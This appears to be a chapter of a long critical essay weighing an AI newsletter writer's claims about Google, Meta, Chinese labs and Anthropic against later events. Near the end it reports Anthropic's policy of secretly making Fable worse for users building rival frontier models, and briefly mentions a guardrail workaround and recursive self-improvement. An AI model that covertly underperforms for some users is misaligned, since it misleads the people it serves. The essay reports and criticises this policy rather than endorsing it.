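The essay attracted more than 800 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, after the user vinhnx posted it as *Google is winning on every AI front*. An early commenter complained that Romero never mentioned TPUs. Romero replied in the thread that his passage on them had been there from the start, behind a paywall that he removed once he saw how much interest the essay had drawn.

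A commenter who had worked at Google made a better objection about the chips, which was that TPUs had given the company no durable advantage because the designers kept fitting them to outdated algorithms and then had to redesign them. Google also had to compete with Nvidia for the same factories in Taiwan. Someone else replied, without giving any data, that TPUs had increased Google's computing capacity tenfold. Anthropic's later orders for TPUs suggest that the chips are at least good enough to train a frontier model.

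Several commenters thought Google was still too attached to search. One compared it to Kodak, which pioneered digital image sensors but failed to exploit them because it had factories, staff and steady revenue in film. Others answered that Google could put advertisements in AI answers as easily as in search results, but the Kodak commenter replied that an AI answer costs far more to produce. This exchange concerned the weakest part of the essay, its treatment of Google's incentives. Romero had blamed Google's slowness on its fear of losing search revenue. He showed that its products had improved but not that its incentives had changed, and in 2025 it still had that revenue to protect.

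Another commenter pointed out that almost nobody is tied to a particular chatbot, so people switch whenever a better model appears. That helps Google when it is behind, but it also means that a lead like the one it held in April 2025 does little to keep users. The complaint that Google had not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, describing the model's testing and limits, was fair too, since the essay never discusses safety.

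### A withdrawal, or a delay?

Fifteen months after he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had no chance, Romero declared Google out of the race. *The Actual Reason Why Google "Fell Out" of the AI Race Changes Everything* argues that Google left on purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic are betting on recursive self-improvement through coding agents. Romero says Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, thinks this is the wrong way to reach AGI and is steering Google towards world models, AI systems that understand and simulate the physical world. Google can take this detour because it is an incumbent, while the start-ups need AI itself to become a business.

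This argument matters because of what Romero calls "escape velocity", the point at which each model speeds up the next so much that competitors can no longer catch up. He quotes Anthropic's claim from 2023 that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", and he thinks it has proved right. He cites three signs that the process has begun: engineers at both companies barely write code any more, an OpenAI model did the later stages of another model's training on its own, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy moved to Anthropic to teach Claude to improve its own training. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of full recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60 per cent.

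These examples make acceleration believable, but they don't show that a lead would be permanent. Romero also says that OpenAI and Anthropic keep overtaking each other and that "anything can happen" during the climb, so he would have to explain why a third company with enough computers couldn't join in. Anthropic's claim also poses a problem for him, because Google trained the best model in the world in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's index, and so should have been one of the companies nobody could catch.

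Romero calls the essay "informed speculation", tells readers to take it with a grain of salt and says that public evidence "doesn't mean I'm right", though the words "the actual reason" in his headline sound more certain. He also warns that Google will never officially confirm the hypothesis, which makes it hard to refute because he already expects a denial. Only paying subscribers can read his case for world models. In the free part, the main evidence is Gemini 3.6 Flash's poor score, which he considers so unacceptable for Google that either the company is falling apart or it wants a bigger prize. He leaves out the ordinary possibility that Google tried to keep up and was late.

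### Turing Post's reply

*Denouncing Bullshit*, an angry reply from another AI newsletter, Turing Post, says that Romero "holds the evidence upside down". Its first objection is that Hassabis doesn't steer Google. Pichai and the company's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, control the budget, and they wanted to win at coding agents. Google had set up a strike team for this purpose, and Brin demanded in a memo to the team that Google "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution". He described the goal as "AI takeoff, or AI that can improve itself", also known as recursive self-improvement. The strike team is very hard to reconcile with a withdrawal, and Turing Post says that Romero himself cites it.

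Turing Post also cites Google's spending. Google planned capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion for 2026, had contractual commitments of more than $800 billion and announced its largest training run yet, for Gemini 4. Its free cash flow turned negative for the first time since it went public. The training run is good evidence that Google was still competing. The total spending is weaker evidence, because the same data centres serve cloud customers, including Anthropic, and would be just as useful for world models.

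The reassignments more strongly suggest that Google hasn't given up on coding agents, because it took its best-known scientists off biology to work on them. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, stood for science for its own sake as much as anyone at Google. Google moved him to the coding team, and within months he left for Anthropic, followed by two AlphaFold colleagues. Turing Post, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google disbanded the AlphaFold team and moved most of the original authors to Gemini projects.

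In the interview that Turing Post quotes, Hassabis said that world models were what he was "mostly spending my research time on". Research took about half his time and products the other half. But he also listed agents, memory and reliability as research areas, said that world models use Gemini "under the hood" and described Gemini as a key part of an eventual AGI. Turing Post adds that he is "highly interested" in recursive self-improvement, but its only evidence is the writer's memory of hearing him say so.

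Turing Post grants that Hassabis and Pichai want different things from AGI, and says Google is both behind and divided. Employees agree that it is behind. "We're behind," one said in Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* in July 2026. In the same article, a DeepMind employee who had worked on training models said Google didn't prioritise coding agents while it was racing to defend search from ChatGPT. An engineer told Nolan much the same, and dated the mistake to the summer of 2025. Both spoke anonymously, so they could be the same person, but two other engineers also told Nolan that neglect of coding had caused the delays. Google's spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve in coding and agents.

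Romero was therefore right that a decision caused the gap, but he seems to have identified the wrong one. Google put chat and search ahead of coding, and realized too late how much coding would matter. This is close to his 2023 explanation that Google was protecting search, and it doesn't assume that Hassabis converted the company to a different theory of intelligence.

Pesce thinks Google has made another choice, which is to rent out computers and sell chips to whichever AI laboratory is winning. He cites projections for the end of 2027 of more than $73 billion in cloud revenue from other companies' AI and $120 billion from TPU sales, against roughly $12 billion now from Google's own Gemini business. These forecasts are second-hand and the comparison mixes dates, but they explain why Google can tolerate being behind. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis,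 told Nolan that having the best model is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do very well without it.

### Hassabis steps aside and Gemini 4 arrives

Poor benchmark scores, resignations and heavy spending are consistent with Google having either withdrawn or been delayed, so they can't show which happened. Better evidence is where Google sent its best people, whether it missed its own deadlines, who gained power when things went wrong and what it built next. If Google had withdrawn, it would have moved people towards world models, stopped promising frontier models for coding, and given Hassabis more control.

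In May 2026 Pichai said that Google's next major model would come in June. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed that date and another in mid-July, and Google never released it. Turing Post attributes the delay to disappointing results after Google refreshed the training data. Google probably didn't hold the model back by choice, since companies don't usually announce release dates for projects they deliberately abandon.

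On 5 August, no more than about two weeks after Romero's essay, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and now reports to Pichai. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left with three other senior researchers to found Discovery Loop, a company in which Google will invest. According to memos quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis wanted time for "the big picture", Pichai wrote that Google must "stay focused on the AI frontier", and Kavukcuoglu said that his main concern was delivering the Gemini roadmap.

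Constantin (2026) observed in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that people disagree about why Hassabis stopped running Google's AI laboratory. Engineers told Nolan that power was shifting from London to California. Google denied this and said Hassabis had an expanded role in science and strategy. If he left operations willingly to think about science, Romero may have understood his tastes quite well. But Hassabis was supposedly steering Google away from the race, and he had now been replaced by a successor who was promising to deliver Gemini. The strike team and Jumper's transfer both came before Romero's essay, which weakens the possible defence that Pichai had just ended a real withdrawal.

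Google announced its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described it as a model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense". Romero had summed up the race that Google had supposedly left as "code + agents + enterprise + RSI", and Google had built Argon for at least the first three. At first only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it. Google opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October, as announced in a second post also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Four weeks later, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the release of another version.

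It is less clear whether Google has caught up. Google said that Argon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks, but *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) also relays a Bloomberg report that some employees found it lacking in internal tests. Google called the report inaccurate. In August, Pesce quoted the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that DeepMind's odds of returning to the state of the art "have dropped to zero", a verdict as absolute as Romero's on OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. If Google's benchmark results hold up, it caught up with GPT-6 Astra about two months after Romero wrote that those who missed the start were "out of the game". By mid-November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models.

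## Meta and Anthropic: openness and safety as competitive choices

Meta and Anthropic have both defended important business decisions as matters of principle. Meta gave its language models away, saying AI should benefit everyone, and Anthropic withheld a model, saying it was too dangerous to release. Each decision also served the company's interests, but that is weak evidence of insincerity, because people can profit from things they believe. A better test of sincerity is how each company acted when its principle conflicted with its interests.

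### Meta's free models

Romero has written much less about Meta than about OpenAI or Google, and a good deal of it is short items in his weekly reviews. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers only. Fortune (2024) reports that the model then leaked, developers liked having such a good model for free, and Meta had to decide that summer whether to release Llama 2 openly.

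A memo by a senior Google engineer leaked in May, between the two releases. The engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning an advantage that competitors can't copy, and that the open-source community would outcompete both. Romero (2023), in *What You May Have Missed #26*, noticed that people's reactions tended to match their affiliations, and he didn't take a side. In August, he passed on a rumour in *Weekly Top Picks #41* (2023) that Meta could already train a Llama 3 about as good as GPT-4 and would open-source everything.

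Free weights lower the prices competitors can charge. A company that sells access to a closed model has to recover the cost of both training and running it. Once Meta publishes a model's weights, any cloud company with enough chips can sell access to that model without paying to train it, and competition among these sellers pushes the price close to the running cost. The closed company can then charge extra only for what its own model does better. If the free model is nearly as good, that extra revenue may not cover much of the training cost.

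Meta can do this because it makes its money from advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2024 that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for closed providers (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). The Llama 2 licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta, which suggests that he had competitors in mind. Fortune (2023) pointed out that this clause fitted badly with the altruistic tone of the announcement.

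Meta then fell behind. In *Weekly Top Picks #105* (2025), Romero called the launch of Llama 4 "a PR disaster", citing its rushed release, an unreleased version of the model and unconfirmed rumours of contaminated data. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, told Big Technology that Meta had put everything it had into Llama 3, including exploratory work meant for later models, so it had little new to build Llama 4 from.

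Zuckerberg responded by having Meta buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, which supplies training data, for $14.3 billion and hire its founder, Alexandr Wang. Altman then said on his brother's podcast that Meta was offering OpenAI's researchers $100 million each. Romero was furious, and in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Meta Offering $100 Million Salaries to Top OpenAI Researchers* he calculated that an average American writer would need 2,000 years to earn that much. He wrote that Zuckerberg "has no principles when it comes to AI", and ended by joking that OpenAI's best people had turned the money down because they loved their work.

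Within two weeks Romero wrote that the nine-figure sum was seemingly "fake news". By then some researchers had also accepted Meta's offers, among them Trapit Bansal, who had helped create OpenAI's reasoning models. Romero's earlier essay had relied on Altman's word, and Altman had an obvious interest in making anyone who left look greedy. Evans (2025) was calmer about the spending, noting that all the deals Meta was then said to be considering would together cost less than the 10 per cent of Facebook that Zuckerberg once paid for WhatsApp. If generative AI is the future, that isn't a wild price for staying in the business.

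In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", because superintelligence would bring new safety problems. Over the next year Meta released some models openly and kept others closed, including its new main model, Muse Spark. It partly reversed course in August 2026. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough for a laptop, and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. It kept that promise in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, under a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets many developers use it for free.

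Meta gave models away while it was challenging GPT-4, grew cautious while it was spending heavily to take the lead, and opened up again after its newer models fell short. This pattern looks strategic. In Zuckerberg's defence, he had already said in 2024 that a large enough change in AI's capabilities might make open release unsafe, so his caution in 2025 wasn't a new excuse. But when Meta returned to openness, he published a 6,500-word essay whose policy proposals "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests", according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic. One proposal was legal protection for distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers. This would let Meta learn from the closed laboratories' work. Meta would show more principle if it published the weights of a model that led the field, on terms that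 its largest competitors could use.

### The Chinese version

By 2026 Chinese companies were putting more pressure on American prices than Meta was. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission, found that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights and charge far less than foreign competitors. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Romero wrote two essays about this in July 2026, after the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The first, *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet*, says that China's lag behind the best American models, which experts had put at six to nine months, was now "zero months, zero weeks, and zero days". But Romero later writes in the same essay that Anthropic and OpenAI "remain slightly ahead". The second statement fits his evidence better, and DW reported the same month that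 China was a few months behind.

He thinks K3 is good mainly because Chinese laboratories can't buy enough advanced chips, which leads them to share discoveries and look for ways to get more from the chips they have. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters divided among almost 900 "experts", groups of parameters that the model uses only when they are relevant. Only 16 experts work at a time, so Moonshot can build a very large model without paying to run all of it for every request.

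In February, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using hundreds of fraudulent accounts to collect 3.4 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Romero thinks Moonshot may well have distilled Claude and also be very good at its job. He argues that distillation can't fully explain K3's performance because K3 beats the best public American models on several benchmarks, and a model can hardly surpass the one it was distilled from. That goes a bit too far, since a company can distil first and then improve the model with its own training. His better argument is that 3.4 million exchanges might matter a lot for the later stages of training but are too few to account for a whole frontier model.

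The first consequence he lists in *7 Consequences of America Finally Losing Its AI Edge to China* is that "frontier capability becomes harder to monetize". Only subscribers can read his reasoning, but the prices in his first essay suggest the size of the effect. K3 cost $0.94 per benchmark task, against $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A 10 per cent discount would not ruin OpenAI, but Anthropic had more to worry about, since K3 was roughly half the price of Opus 4.8 and somewhat better. These prices also predate Moonshot's planned release of the weights, after which other companies could try to undercut it.

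### Anthropic and its customers

Romero first wrote about Anthropic as Google's proxy in an "AI proxy war" with Microsoft, whose proxy was OpenAI. Google was investing $300 million for about 10 per cent of Anthropic in February 2023, and he thought it liked the start-up's more research-minded values. He also agreed with a suggestion from Jim Fan of Nvidia that large companies keep AI start-ups at a distance, like nuclear reactors, so that they get the power if all goes well and the start-up takes the blame if it doesn't. This explains what Google wanted but leaves out Anthropic's own aim, which turned out to be having many partners, including Google's competitors.

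Three years later Romero had a much clearer idea of the business. *Weekly Top Picks #114* (16 February 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $30 billion and that its run-rate revenue had reached $14 billion after growing tenfold a year for three years. Its programming tool, Claude Code, accounted for more than $2.5 billion of that revenue, a figure that had more than doubled since 1 January. In April he complained that Anthropic cared more about agents and coding than about writing, which he values but brings in little money.

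The same February review describes an odd conversation between the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei thought there was about an even chance that AI would match "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. But he wouldn't commit to $1 trillion of computing power for 2027, since being wrong by a year could bankrupt the company. Romero calls this both prudence and cognitive dissonance. It seems mostly prudent, because a bet with even odds of destroying the company is a bad one.

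### The pledge and the Pentagon

That month the US Department of Defense was pressing Anthropic to allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI, Google and xAI had been more accommodating. Romero thought the anonymous briefings against Anthropic looked like a pressure campaign, and wrote that the result would show how well safety commitments hold up when the customer is the military.

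Eleven days later, the summary of *Weekly Top Picks #115* (2026) reported that Amodei had refused the Pentagon's demand. But it also said, under the heading "Anthropic drops AI safety", that Anthropic had "quietly dropped its core safety pledge" on the same day that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued his ultimatum. Romero asked whether this was "coincidence or design" and reserved his answer for subscribers.

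The heading claims more than the summary does. Anthropic's best-known promise, made in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, was to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. A company can give up a promise like that and still do a lot of safety work. The same month it weakened the pledge, Anthropic published a risk report that raised concerns about speeding up developers whose models posed similar risks to its own, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The timing is also weak evidence that the change was a deliberate strategy, because the Pentagon wanted permission for surveillance and weapons, not a weaker training pledge. But a promise to pause is only worth something if it holds when pausing would be expensive, so the change does damage Anthropic's claim to put safety first.

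The refusal is the best evidence in Anthropic's favour. The government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk within hours, and OpenAI signed its own deal hours later. The company had known for at least a week and a half that it might lose the Pentagon as a customer, and it couldn't have known how the public would react. The consequences have also lasted. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, although a California court had found a parallel one to be unconstitutional retaliation.

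According to Romero's obituary for OpenAI in The Algorithmic Bridge, people uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the usual rate that day, a boycott called QuitGPT grew to 2.5 million participants in a week and later to 4 million, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in the US App Store. Romero writes that Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of January to $19 billion in March as "a direct result" of OpenAI's deal and Anthropic's good products.

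His own February review shows that this explanation can't be right for much of the growth. Anthropic's run rate had already reached $14 billion by mid-February, before OpenAI signed anything, so half of the $10 billion increase came too early to be explained this way. Much of the other half would probably have come anyway. Tenfold growth in a year is about 21 per cent a month, which would turn $14 billion into $17 billion a month later. That leaves about $2 billion for the Pentagon affair and everything else to explain, or somewhat more if the $19 billion figure dates from early March.

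The boycott couldn't have filled even that gap. If all 4 million participants had bought a $20 monthly subscription to Claude, they would have added $960 million to the run rate, and that is a high estimate because most ChatGPT users pay nothing. The affair may have helped Anthropic more with business customers, but large companies rarely choose a supplier in two or three weeks. Romero ends the obituary by saying that OpenAI is about to learn that it is better to be good than to be first, but the revenue figures suggest that Anthropic's growth came mostly from its strength in coding.

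### Mythos, and who may use it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. It explained that Mythos had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that criminals or hostile governments could exploit such flaws before anyone fixed them. Anthropic therefore started Project Glasswing, which gave access to partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia so that they could find and fix the vulnerabilities first.

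Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, compares Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos with OpenAI's in 2019 to withhold GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it for disinformation. OpenAI released GPT-2 six months later. Romero still isn't sure whether the delay was marketing, but he leans towards thinking that the worry was real. He says OpenAI held GPT-2 back because it didn't know what the model could do, whereas Anthropic held Mythos back because of what it knew the model could do. The comparison is a good one, and this difference makes Anthropic's warning easier to check, since people can test whether a browser has a vulnerability.

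He calls Mythos a "nuke for code" and asks whether readers expected to buy something so powerful by monthly subscription. He predicted that only three to five companies, all in the United States, would be able to build such a system in the next few months. That prediction started to look doubtful only three months later, in July, when he described Kimi K3 as "almost on par" with Mythos. He was comparing general benchmarks, though, so K3 may still be worse at breaking into software.

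Eight days after this fairly sympathetic essay, Romero (2026) published a much angrier one, *Why You Can't Trust Anthropic Anymore*. He notes that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 and published a chart showing that Mythos beat it on all 11 benchmarks they shared. Customers weren't allowed to use Mythos, but they could see how much better it was. He declares that "the non-democratic era of AI has started" and that the industry has passed "the point of no return". One paid section is titled "'AI' Stands for 'Appeasing Investors'", which suggests he suspects a financial motive.

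Unequal access is a problem, even when the reason for it is good. But the free part of the essay gives no example of Anthropic misleading anyone. The company announced the model, explained its decision and published the unflattering comparison itself. Holding Mythos back cost Anthropic sales, though perhaps fewer than one might think, since it was already short of computing power.

In June, about two months after the supposed point of no return, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safety guardrails, to the public. Days later the US government, worried about a way around those guardrails, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone until 1 July, so during those weeks it was the government, not Anthropic, that kept the public from using Fable 5.

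### Thompson on the usefulness of belief

The launch of Fable also gave Romero's complaint better support than the delay had, because a supplier that secretly gives some customers a worse product gives much more reason for distrust than one that openly refuses to sell. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson of the business newsletter Stratechery describes two new policies. Anthropic would keep all users' data for 30 days, including data from companies whose data it had promised not to keep. It would also secretly make Fable worse at helping people develop competing frontier models. Anthropic expected this second policy to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and after criticism it agreed to hand such requests to an older model and tell the user.

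Thompson starts from the same problem that Romero saw in Chinese open models. Laboratories spend billions on models that others soon copy, so to make money they have to own the product that people use every day. To do that, they need data on how people work, and slowing down competitors helps. Anthropic's new policies served all these aims, and the company justified them on safety grounds. Thompson thinks these justifications work because Anthropic sincerely believes them. That belief attracts researchers who want to feel responsible for a dangerous technology and spares the company the internal fights that weakened OpenAI. In another passage, which the software developer Manton Reece (2026) quotes, Thompson writes that he sees a "hard-nosed but understandable business decision" where Anthropic's supporters see a regrettable but necessary safety decision.

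This is more convincing than calling Anthropic's warnings marketing, because it explains why the company behaves so consistently. It also explains why sincerity isn't very reassuring, since people who are sure of their good intentions may not notice when they are serving themselves. Thompson goes too far when he concludes that Anthropic's leaders want "power over everything and everyone". The stated reason for the hidden limits was a narrower worry about developers without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic applied the limits to everyone developing frontier models, however good their safeguards, which looks more like protecting a lead.

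His theory also has trouble with decisions that cost Anthropic money. Refusing the Pentagon fits the theory only if one counts the gains in reputation and recruitment, and almost any decision can look profitable if one counts enough indirect benefits. The data policy is a better test. Anthropic has said that it won't train its models on the data it keeps, but Thompson suspects that it will eventually do so if customers put up with the policy.
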